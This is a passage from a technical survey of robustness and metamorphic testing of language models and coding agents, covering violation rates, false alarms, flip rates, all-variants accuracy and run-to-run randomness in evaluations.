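Cho and colleagues built LLMORPH for the 2025 study introduced in the first section. They implemented 36 of the 191 relations in their catalogue, some suited to many tasks and some to only one, and preferred those that were easy to understand. They sampled 1,000 items from a public dataset for each of four tasks: answering questions about a passage, natural language inference, scoring sentiment, and relation extraction. Where an item had two parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis, they changed each part separately and then both together when they could.

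Cho and colleagues used ordinary code to make simple changes, such as adding spaces, and the language model Hermes 2 to make harder ones, such as paraphrases. Hermes 2 was also one of the three models they tested, along with GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results. The versions they tested are now two to three years old, dating from November 2023 (GPT-4), January 2024 (Hermes 2) and July 2024 (Llama).

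The paper on the tool gives a simple example, from the slightly later model GPT-4o, that still takes some care to judge. The passage was "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", and the question asked which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", but after LLMORPH added some random spaces it answered "cirque". The first answer is right because the instructions said to use only the passage, which doesn't mention anything that glaciers form. Cho and colleagues say that cirques form glaciers and not the reverse. But glaciers do carve cirques, so the second answer is true, though the passage doesn't support it.

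Across the 36 relations, an average of 18% of tests ended in a violation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. Question answering had the fewest violations (12%) and relation extraction the most (32%).

The rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%, but both extremes come from relations that do more than reword. One relation with a rate of about 0% says that if a first sentence implies a second, and the second implies a third, the model must not call the first and third contradictory. This is easy to satisfy, since either of the other two labels will do. The 80% rate comes from swapping two entities in an asymmetrical relation, where the answer should reverse. The rates for rewording alone were closer together:

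| Change to the input | Violations |
|---|---|
| None (the same input twice) | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | 10% |
| Irrelevant sentence at the end | 11% |
| Translation into another language and back | 16% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |
| Synonyms | 19% |
| Misspelled word | 20% |
| Keyboard mistakes | 21% |

The first row is the most useful for interpreting the rest. If 10% of pairs disagree when the input hasn't changed, a rate of 17% for paraphrases can't mean that paraphrasing changed 17% of the answers. The 10% includes random variation by the model and probably some comparison errors. Subtracting it from the other rates would give only a rough estimate of the effect of rewording, because the mix of tasks differs between rows.

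### Violations compared with labels

The four datasets have labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether each source answer was right. The table shows the approximate share of all tests in each combination:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Violation | 11% | 10% |

The figures appear to be averages of the breakdowns by relation, task and model. With rounding, they add up to 101%, and the violations come to 21%, not 18%.

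The source answer was wrong in about 37 of every 100 tests (27 + 10), and the metamorphic test flagged only 10 of those 37, or about 27%. It missed the rest mostly because the model gave the same wrong answer to both wordings.

By the same calculation, the test flagged about one in eight wrong source answers in question answering and about one in three in relation extraction. The relation extraction figure is less trustworthy because many of the "wrong" answers were probably acceptable. Two entities can be related in several ways, but the researchers kept only one label for each item. David Bowie, for instance, is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity".

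A better model's remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to catch. The test flagged about 19% of GPT-4's wrong source answers, compared with 28% of Hermes 2's. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models from the Qwen and Llama families the same question repeatedly. They called a wrong default answer a self-consistent error if 15 more random samples all had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

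Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. Its score was the chance that it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The experiment repeated questions without rewording them, and rewording might change some of the wrong answers. Still, a model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times seems likely to give it again to a close paraphrase.

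The best argument for metamorphic testing is the 11% of tests that had a correct source answer but still showed a violation, because checking the source answer against its label would have found nothing wrong. Some of these violations are false alarms, however. Cho and colleagues conclude that metamorphic testing complements labelled testing, which is fair, but they used the label only on the source answer. When a rewrite keeps the meaning, the same label applies to the follow-up answer, so a tester with labels could have graded both answers and found many of the same faults.

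### How many violations were real faults

To find out how common false alarms were, Cho and colleagues randomly selected three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, and divided them among themselves to read. They judged 62% to be real faults. They read 967 violations according to the body of their paper, but 937 according to its introduction, the LLMORPH paper and Terragni's article.

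Drawing three violations from every combination gives rare kinds of violation the same weight as common ones. So 62% is an average over kinds of test, and the share of all violations that were real could be higher or lower. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

The most common cause of false alarms was a bad rewrite. LLMORPH's misspelling rule turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", and failing to understand "apitpul" isn't much of a fault in a model. False alarms also occurred when a relation required a different answer but the rewrite had changed too little.

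Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% of false alarms occurred because the embedding comparison counted two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different answers. In relation extraction, 24% occurred because the two answers differed but were both correct, as when a model described Charles II as the "son" of Charles I and then as his "successor". Natural language inference had no false alarms of this kind, since its answers are labels.

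Cho and colleagues describe their average false-alarm rate of 38% as comparable to earlier work on language software, which is a little generous. They list the lowest and highest rates from 15 earlier studies, and in 11 of those even the highest rate was below 38%. But the earlier studies covered different tasks, and eight of them were on translation, so the comparison doesn't show that language models make the problem worse.

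False alarms may become a larger share of reports as models improve. Let q be the share of pairs in which the model really makes a mistake that breaks the relation, d the chance that the test reports such a pair, and a the chance that it reports a pair where the model did nothing wrong. The share of reports that are real is then

qd / (qd + (1 − q)a)

Suppose d is 0.9 and a is 0.05. If the model makes such a mistake in 10% of pairs, about 67% of reports are real. If a better model makes one in 2% of pairs, the share drops to about 27%, even though the test is no worse. Cho and colleagues found similar shares of real faults for all three of their models, but those models' violation rates did not differ much.

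### Running the failed tests again

A model's answers can vary even when the input doesn't, so Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failing groups (each a source input with its follow-ups) nine times. Counting the original run, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. Cho and colleagues conclude that random variation isn't a major concern.

That seems reasonable for an average over many thousands of tests, but less so for any single report. The other 38% of groups passed at least half the time, and 8% failed only in the original run. The researchers also didn't rerun the groups that had passed, and some of those would presumably have failed on another attempt. A later section covers how to allow for this variation in the statistics.

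Failures that repeated in every run were no more likely to be real. Among the violations the researchers had read, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 23% of the false alarms. False alarms from bad rewrites were the most persistent, at 46%, because the faulty input stayed the same in every run. At most 11% of the false alarms from comparing outputs recurred in all ten, because the model often gave a different answer that the comparison could handle. A tester who keeps only the failures that repeat will therefore remove many comparison errors but keep most of the bad rewrites.

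### Exact relations and newer models

False alarms from bad rewrites are much less of a problem if the tester can prove that the relation holds. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) argues that people usually guess the relations, which weakens metamorphic testing, but that they can prove them in mathematical optimisation. For example, if a company's budget grows and nothing else changes, its maximum profit can't fall, because it could leave the extra money unspent. If a language model writes a program to find that maximum and the program breaks this relation, the program must be faulty.

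*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses formal logic in a similar way and comes closest to repeating Cho and colleagues' work on newer models. Each problem gives some premises and a conclusion, and the model answers "True", "False" or "Unknown". The researchers rewrite the problem as a logical formula, apply a rule that provably keeps its meaning, and have a language model translate the result back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird".

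They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, on 3,091 pairs of problems. Violation rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, with GPT-5.2 at 26.8%. These rates are higher than the 18% that Cho and colleagues found, but the tasks and relations are different, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are less stable. Changing the order of the premises or repeating one caused violations in 16% of pairs, while replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols caused them in 33%.

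Zhou and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1.38%, compared with 38% in the earlier study. Part of the improvement is probably real, since the answers are labels and the rewriting starts from exact rules. But the check was less thorough. They sampled 360 violations and had another language model, GPT-5.4, look for follow-up problems that didn't match their formulas. It flagged 54, and people confirmed a change of meaning in four. One further false alarm came from misreading an answer. People didn't check the other 306 problems for changes of meaning, so any change that GPT-5.4 missed counted as a real fault of the model under test.

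The newer models were also often consistently wrong. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong source answer in 26.7% of pairs, and the published figures imply that the test flagged 38% of those wrong answers (10.3% of all pairs). For the other five models, the test flagged between 29% (o4-mini) and 50% (DeepSeek Reasoner) of wrong source answers. These shares are higher than the 27% from the earlier study, but the test still missed at least half of the wrong source answers for every model.

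Better prompting reduced the problem. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and asked for an answer without reasoning, 18–29% of pairs had two wrong answers and no violation. The range fell to 10–18% when they gave worked examples and asked the models to reason step by step.

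## Average accuracy and stability on each item

A tester with an oracle can grade the model's answers to both the original and the reworded version of every item. Most studies report the accuracy on each version, but these two figures don't show whether the model got the same items right both times.

### Four outcomes for each item

Pairing each item's grades from before and after the rewrite gives a two-by-two table. Of N items, the model gets B right before the rewrite and T right after. R items are right both times, L are lost (right before, wrong after), and G are gained (wrong before, right after).

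| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | R | L | B |
| Wrong before | G | N − R − L − G | N − B |
| Total | T | N − T | N |

So B = R + L and T = R + G. Four measures follow:

- The accuracy change is (T − B)/N. This equals (G − L)/N, because R cancels out.
- Conditional robustness is R/B, the share of the originally correct items that stay correct.
- Invariance failure is L/B, which is one minus conditional robustness.
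- The flip rate is (L + G)/N, the share of all items whose correctness changes in either direction.

These measures can point in opposite directions. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* gives an example with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small open model for code. The model wrote hardware assertions stating when each of 295 assignments in circuit descriptions takes effect, and the rewrite gave the signals neutral names:

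| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 128 | 31 | 159 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 76 | 136 |
| Total | 188 | 107 | 295 |

Renaming raised accuracy from 53.9% to 63.7%, but these averages don't show how many individual answers changed. The model lost 31 of its 159 correct answers, an invariance failure of 19.5%, and 91 of the 295 items (30.8%) flipped between correct and incorrect. This may be because the original names were misleading in some places and useful in others.

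The 295 items come from only 40 circuits, and items from the same circuit tend to succeed or fail together. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the accuracy change runs from −2.5 to +21.6 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The interval for invariance failure is 8.8% to 30.6%. The share of answers lost can't be negative, so an interval above zero is weak evidence, but even the lower end is a substantial loss. The paper tested two models on three rewrites each, and invariance failure ranged from 9.7% to 27.0% across the six cases.

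### How little the two accuracies determine

Suppose a study publishes only N, B and T. The number of items right both times, R, can't be larger than B or T. It also can't be smaller than B + T − N, because two groups that together exceed N must overlap by at least the excess. Since L = B − R, it follows that

max(0, B − T) ≤ L ≤ min(B, N − T)

In the DeepSeek example, accuracy was 53.9% before renaming and 63.7% after. The model could have produced those figures by keeping every correct answer and gaining 29 more, or by losing 107 and gaining 136, which would flip 82% of all items. L could therefore have been anything from 0 to 107, and invariance failure anything from 0 to 67%. If correctness after renaming had been unrelated to correctness before, the model would have lost about 36% of its correct answers. It actually lost 19.5%, which is roughly halfway between perfect stability and no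 connection.

The range is much narrower for models that get nearly everything right. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models to predict what short Python functions return. They then replaced the names in each function with random ones from real Python projects. The limits on invariance failure in this table follow from their published accuracies, assuming that both cover the same programs:

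| Model | Accuracy, original names | Accuracy, random names | Least possible invariance failure | Greatest possible invariance failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 23.7% | 24.4% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 66.1% | 3.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 42.6% | 40.5% | 5.0% | 100% |

The two averages are enough to show that GPT-5.2 lost about 24% of its correct answers. They show almost nothing about how many the Qwen model lost. Its accuracy fell by only two points, but it could have lost all its original correct answers and gained nearly as many new ones.

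Many studies fall between these cases. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing easy science questions lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 84% to 74%. This puts invariance failure, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, between 12% and 31%. The paper also describes answers that changed from wrong to right, so the rate is probably above the minimum.

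Even if a test finds no significant change in average accuracy, many individual answers may have changed. Spiess and colleagues used McNemar's test, which in its basic form calculates (L − G)²/(L + G), where L is the number of correct answers lost after rewording and G is the number gained. A model that loses 100 correct answers and gains 100 scores zero, the same as one that loses five and gains five.

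### The same pattern on reworded questions

If a study publishes both the flip rate, (L + G)/N, and the accuracy change, (G − L)/N, a reader can work out the losses and gains separately. L/N is (flip rate − accuracy change)/2, and G/N is (flip rate + accuracy change)/2.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of this kind for 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The researchers paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, filtered out paraphrases that seemed to change the question, and switched off random sampling of the answers. Human readers checked about 1,250 pairs of original and paraphrased questions and agreed that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing, depending on the benchmark. For each question, the researchers compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all the wordings.

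On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49.2% to 53.0% in this comparison, while 22.0% of questions changed grade. The model went from right to wrong on 9.1% of all questions and from wrong to right on 12.9%. Its invariance failure was therefore about 18%, close to the DeepSeek result on a very different task. GPT-4o scored 79.2% both times, but 9.7% of questions changed grade, so it lost about 6% of its correct answers and gained as many new ones.

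Faghih and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen-3 1.7B didn't change on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, yet 23.1% of questions got a different grade. This is their most striking figure, but it needs careful reading. On factual questions the graders also used a third grade, "not attempted", so a change from a wrong answer to no answer counts as a mismatch. The same model's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much this can matter. The model got 1.1% right in the original wording and 0.6% by majority, so at most 1.7% of questions can have changed between correct and not correct. Nearly all of the 21.8% mismatch rate therefore came from the model switching between answering wrongly and not answering, which is a kind of instability but not a loss of correct answers.

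### Several variants of each item

When items have more than one variant, average accuracy doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few items or spread across many. Suppose a model is tested on 100 items with five variants each and fails 50 of the 500 runs, for an average accuracy of 90%. If the failures are all five variants of ten items, the model gets the other 90 items right in every wording. If the failures fall on 50 different items, the model gets one wording wrong on half of the items.

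All-variants accuracy distinguishes these cases. It counts an item only if the model answers every variant correctly:

(1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer to variant j of item i is right and 0 if it is wrong, so one wrong answer makes that item's product zero. In the example, all-variants accuracy is 90% if the failures fall on 10 items and 50% if they fall on 50. In general, if each item has k variants and the model answers a fraction f of all runs incorrectly, all-variants accuracy is at most 1 − f and at least 1 − kf (or zero if 1 − kf is negative).

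On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of questions right in the original wording and averaged 89.7% over all the wordings. But it got 15.1% of questions right in some wordings and wrong in others, so its all-variants accuracy was at most 84.9%.

Faghih and colleagues also measured any-variant accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording. In some cases it was about 30 percentage points higher than accuracy on the original wording. They treat it as an estimate of what the model knows but can't reliably retrieve, which seems too generous, since a model that was guessing would have more chances to guess right with more wordings. Any-variant accuracy therefore rises with the number of wordings, just as all-variants accuracy falls. They found that the gap between these two measures was widest for models of middling accuracy. This is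 partly arithmetic, because a model that gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong has little room for a gap.

Some studies instead publish the spread, the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across prompts. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured it for ten small models, using prompts that differed in wording, instruction order and whether they included worked examples. On a sentiment task, the spread was 2.8 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 50 points for Mistral-7B. A large spread is a clear sign that a model is sensitive to the prompt, but answers to individual items can change even when the spread is small. If the 50 failures in the example above fall on 50 different items, with ten in each of the five wordings, the model scores 90% on every wording and the spread is zero.

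### ReCode's worst-case measures

In 2022, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, brought worst-case measures like these to code generation. They rewrote programming problems in more than 30 ways, changing the description of the task, the function's name, or the syntax and layout of half-finished code. For each kind of rewrite they made s random variants, usually five, and ran the model's code against unit tests. When the model makes one attempt per prompt, their three measures are:

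- Robust pass is the share of problems that the model solves in all s variants, which is all-variants accuracy.
- Robust drop is the original accuracy minus robust pass, divided by the original accuracy.
- Robust relative is the share of problems whose result can change. It adds the problems solved originally but failed in at least one variant to those failed originally but solved in at least one.

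If the model makes n attempts at each prompt, the researchers group attempt 1 on every variant into one set, attempt 2 into another, and so on. If all the attempts are correct in c of the n sets, the chance that k sets drawn at random include at least one fully correct set is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Robust pass is the average of this chance over all problems.

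The measures disagree about which model is best. The table shows the results of rewriting the task descriptions in HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, for the three models that each came first out of nine on one measure:

| Model | Original accuracy | Robust pass (higher is better) | Robust drop (lower is better) | Robust relative (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 30.5% | **12.8%** | 58.0% | 35.4% |
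| CodeGen-2B-mono | 23.2% | 12.2% | **47.4%** | 20.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 12.2% | 3.7% | 70.0% | **11.0%** |

The larger CodeGen model leads on robust pass by one problem, 21 to 20. GPT-J looks the most stable on robust relative only because it solved so few problems to begin with. It solved 20 originally and just six in every variant, so at least 14 of its 20 successes failed in some wording. It got most of the other problems wrong in every form, and those count as stable.

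Robust drop can understate the share of correct answers lost, because a problem that the model failed originally but solved in every variant raises robust pass and offsets a loss. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing all three measures.

Worst-case scores fall as testers add variants. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each version of a problem right, independently of the others, it has a 90% chance of getting five right and a 36% chance of getting 50 right. In the table above, a model had to solve a problem under ten kinds of rewrite, with up to five variants each, for it to count as solved. Wang and colleagues found that robust drop and robust relative grew as s, the number of variants per kind of rewrite, rose from one to ten, so scores with different values of s are not comparable. They recommended five as a compromise between stricter testing and less computation. *CodeFort*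 (2024), which trained models to withstand these rewrites, used ten to show differences between models more clearly.

A larger group of rewrites is also more likely to include a bad one. Human judges rated about 90% of a sample of ReCode's rewrites as keeping the meaning exactly. If the rest were spread at random, about 41% of groups of five would contain at least one that changed the meaning, and almost every group of 50 would. One synonym rewrite replaced "are" with "equal" and "string" with "chain", so the task referred to words that "equal at least 4 character long in a chain". Rewrites like this probably caused some of the drop that Wang and colleagues measured.

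### The same program with different inputs

Spiess and colleagues applied the all-or-nothing rule to changes in a program's input rather than its code, and call the result program-level strict robustness. For a function that adds the letter "a" to the end of a word, the right prediction is "cata" for the input "cat" and "doga" for "dog". This tests whether a model that predicts one output correctly can predict the others too. It doesn't test whether an answer survives rewording, because the right answer changes with the input. The oracle is easy to get because the tester can run the program.

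The measure is the share of programs for which the model predicts the output correctly on every changed input. The researchers used 684 programs with ten changed inputs each:

| Model | Original input | Average over changed inputs | All ten changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97% | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 80% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 41% | 42% | 17% |
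| Nemotron 7B | 46% | 43% | 4% |

The last two models, Qwen and Nemotron, have almost the same average, but Qwen predicted all ten outputs for about four times as many programs. Nemotron's correct predictions were scattered across programs, so it rarely got a whole program right. GPT-5.2 is less erratic than one might think from its 56%. Its failures must have been concentrated in particular programs, because if they had fallen at random, only about 10% of programs would have had ten correct predictions.

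GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model. Spiess and colleagues ran these models with their default settings and a prompt from an earlier benchmark, so the comparison may partly reflect those choices. When they told GPT-5.2 to track data types and to consider that a program might crash, its accuracy fell to 76% on both the original and the changed inputs, and its strict robustness fell to 50%. The gap between original and changed inputs almost disappeared, from 19.5 percentage points to 0.2, but mainly because the model became much less accurate on the original inputs. A small gap is therefore a good result only if accuracy on the original inputs is high.

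### What each measure leaves out

Conditional robustness ignores gains. If DeepSeek had lost the same 31 answers and gained none, its conditional robustness would still have been 80.5%, but its accuracy would have fallen to 43.4% instead of rising to 63.7%. The flip rate counts gains and losses alike, so a model that corrects a mistake after a rewrite looks as unstable as one that makes a new mistake.

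Both measures are hard to interpret for weak models. A model that gets everything wrong has a flip rate of zero, and its conditional robustness is undefined because B is zero. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measures the variance of each item's score across prompt templates, which is also zero if the model is wrong with every template. It therefore also reports an average over solvable items only. The percentages are also unstable when a model has few correct answers. Qwen-3 1.7B answered only about a dozen SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording, so each answer lost would add about eight percentage points to its invariance failure.

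Comparing the conditional robustness of two models is difficult, even if both have plenty of correct answers, because each model is scored only on the items it originally got right. A weaker model's correct answers are probably on the easy items, where answers are also likely to stay correct after a rewrite. A tester can instead compare the models on the items that both originally got right, but this leaves out the hard items that only the stronger model got right.

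All of these measures also require that the oracle works equally well before and after the change. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason step by step before answering multiple-choice science questions, and their average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. The scoring program read only the first character of each response, which was now usually the start of a sentence. When the researchers rescored the same responses by finding the final answer, they recovered 94% of the lost accuracy. In a transition table, most of those scoring errors would have looked like changes from correct to incorrect answers.

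### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the decision. A company that wants a model to answer many customers' questions mostly needs to know how many answers will be right, so it should look at average accuracy over wordings like those its customers use. Conditional robustness adds little here, because a customer who gets a wrong answer doesn't care whether another wording would have worked.

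The change in accuracy is the relevant measure for a team deciding whether to rename everything in its circuit descriptions before giving them to a model. DeepSeek's gain of 9.8 points would be a reason to rename if it held up on more circuits. If a team has already checked the model's answers and wants to know whether it can rename things and run the model again without rechecking, the relevant measure is invariance failure. Losing 19.5% of the correct answers would be a good reason to recheck every answer.

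All-variants accuracy suits cases where a single failure is serious, or where someone can keep rewording a request until the model gets it wrong. The tester should choose the number and kinds of variants in advance and read the variants that failed, since one bad rewrite is enough to fail an item.

The flip rate is useful for comparing models with close benchmark scores. If each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the items are independent, rewording typically changes accuracy by about √(L + G)/N. With 91 flips in 295 items, this is 3.2 percentage points, so a two-point lead on one wording could easily disappear on another.

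A study can report both average accuracy and stability on each item. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* recommends publishing the original accuracy, conditional robustness and the flip rate. Together with N, these give all four counts in the transition table. The original accuracy gives B, conditional robustness then gives R and L, and the flip rate gives G. Studies with several variants would need to publish the grade for every item in every variant, because the table for one pair of wordings doesn't show whether the model fails on the same items in other wordings.

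## Random variation between runs, and tests of coding agents

Invariance failure and the flip rate both count answers that change between correct and incorrect, but some answers would change even without rewording. Suppose a model answers every item correctly with probability 0.7, whatever the wording, and the tester runs each version once. Of the items it gets right the first time, it will get 30% wrong the second time, so the expected invariance failure is 30%. An item flips if the model is right and then wrong (0.7 × 0.3) or wrong and then right (0.3 × 0.7), so the expected flip rate is 42%. Both rates come entirely from random variation between runs, though a tester could mistake them for high sensitivity to wording.

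The number of flips to expect from chance depends on the model's accuracy on each item, not just its average accuracy. A model that always gets the same 70% of items right and the rest wrong scores 70% with no flips. If the model gets item i right with probability pᵢ, the expected flip rate is the average of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) across items. Items that the model gets right half the time contribute the most.

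Coding agents seem to have many items like that. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 fault reports from real Python projects. An agent solves a task if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. The researchers combined three open models with two agent programs and two settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in total. In one combination, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, but they estimated that it would solve only 15.5% every time in five runs. So of the tasks it solves in one run, it would fail about 55% at least once in the next four. A tester who got the same 15.5% from five rewrites instead of five identical runs might have wrongly attributed the failures to the rewording.

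### Subtracting the flips that chance explains

The remedy is to run the unchanged input again, count the changes in the same way, and report only the excess. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model gets item i right in its original wording, and qᵢ its average chance over the rewordings. Going from the original to a rewording, the model loses item i with probability pᵢ(1 − qᵢ). Between two runs of the original, it loses the item with probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Subtracting the second from the first leaves pᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ), so over all items

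excess invariance failure = Σ pᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) / Σ pᵢ

If rewording lowers the chance from 0.7 to 0.6 on every item, the tester sees an invariance failure rate of 40%. The control runs give a rate of 30%, so the real fall is the difference, 10 percentage points. Cho and colleagues included such a control in their language tests, and 10% of pairs disagreed even though the input was the same.

Subtraction works less well for the flip rate because the excess for one item, (pᵢ − qᵢ)(2pᵢ − 1), is negative when a rewording makes a hard item harder. If a rewording lowers the model's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.2, the original and the rewording get different grades 44% of the time, but two runs of the original do so 48% of the time.

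Even the excess invariance failure can miss an effect of rewording. It is zero if rewording lowers the success rate from 0.7 to 0.4 on half of the items and raises it from 0.7 to 1.0 on the other half. To detect such an effect, the tester has to estimate each item's success rate in both forms, which takes many runs per item.

The control runs also have to be new. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, chose tasks that one agent had already solved, then ran it again on the same unchanged code. It succeeded 63.3% of the time, partly because it had a fixed budget this time. If they had used the first run as the control, the baseline would have been 100%, and every failure on rewritten code would have looked like an effect of the rewriting.

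### What setting the temperature to zero solves

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly it chooses each one. At temperature zero it always chooses the most likely token, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores at temperature zero varied from run to run. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored between 19.8% and 25.2% with one of the agent programs. Across all 12 combinations, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage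 points.

A small difference between runs can grow, because each token depends on the ones before it. In one task, an agent had to change how the web framework Django splits a list into pages. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

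Setting the temperature to zero makes runs diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler agent program, the median position at which two runs first differed moved from token 5 to token 56. But the model's success rate also fell, from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a test at temperature zero may measure performance quite different from what users get.

Removing the randomness completely would leave another problem, because a tiny shift in probability can still change the answer. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 50.1% and another 49.9%, and a harmless rewording reverses the two figures. At temperature zero the answer changes every time, but at a normal temperature the model gets the item right about as often as before. The change at temperature zero is a real effect of the rewording, but it shows only that the two answers were almost equally likely. Running the same pair again can't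 reveal this because the result will be the same, but trying several different rewordings can.

This matters for the study of hardware assertions in the previous section, *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, which used temperature zero and reports no repeated runs on the unchanged circuits. Both models ran on a single computer, so their answers would probably be much the same on a repeat run. Even so, where a model was right on the original circuit and wrong on the rewritten one, it may have only slightly favored the correct answer to begin with in some cases.

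### Items that come from the same program

A tester who has measured an effect needs to know how precise the measurement is. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the result would vary with other samples.

The tester has to decide whether to draw single items or groups of related items. In the hardware study, the model wrote all the assertions for one circuit in a single response, so one misunderstanding could make several items fail together. Drawing the 295 items separately would treat those failures as independent evidence. The study therefore drew whole circuits, each with all its items, 10,000 times.

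This choice changes the conclusion about DeepSeek's 9.8-point gain from renaming. The standard formula for paired results, which assumes the items are independent, would give a 95% interval of about +3.6 to +16.1 points, which would look like a clear improvement. Drawing whole circuits gave −2.5 to +21.6, which includes zero. That interval is nearly twice as wide, so the 295 items carry about as much information as 80 independent ones. Several rewordings of the same question also need to be drawn as a group.

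### More variants, or more runs of each

Suppose a tester can afford R runs on rewritten versions of one task. The tester could make R variants and run each once, or make fewer and run each several times. Mahmud and colleagues derived the best split for estimating the average success rate:

1. The agent solves variant V with probability p_V. The average over all variants is μ, the quantity to estimate, and the variance of p_V between variants is σ².
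2. A single run of V succeeds or fails, with variance p_V(1 − p_V). The average of this over the variants is ν, the noise within a variant.
3. The success rate over K runs of one randomly chosen variant has variance σ² + ν/K.
4. With N variants, the variance of the overall average is (σ² + ν/K)/N. Since N = R/K, this equals (Kσ² + ν)/R.

The estimate is right on average for any number of runs per variant, K, but its variance grows with K, so one run per variant is best. Repeating a variant reduces only the noise within that variant, while adding a new one also samples the differences between variants.

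For example, suppose the agent solves half of the variants with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. Then μ is 0.7, σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.17. With 20 runs:

| Variants | Runs of each | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.0105 | 10 points |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0125 | 11 points |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0185 | 14 points |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0485 | 22 points |

The advantage disappears if all the variants are equally hard, because σ² is then zero. The formula also assumes that making a variant costs almost nothing compared with running the agent, which is reasonable when a program does the rewriting.

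One run per variant is a poor way to find the harmful variants, though. If the agent succeeds on 14 of 20 variants, it may have a 70% chance on every one, or it may always solve 14 and never solve the other six. Only repeated runs of the same variants can distinguish these cases. So the best design for estimating the average damage can't measure the worst damage, which may matter more to someone relying on the agent.

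To estimate the average effect over a whole benchmark, it is best to spread a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible. Concentrating the runs on a few tasks makes the average less precise but gives more information about each of those tasks.

### A test of coding agents with control runs

Mahmud and colleagues took the second course in a test of coding agents published in August 2026. The test used 54 tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. For each task, they ran each agent 20 times on the unchanged code and once on each of 20 rewritten variants made by the sampler described earlier.

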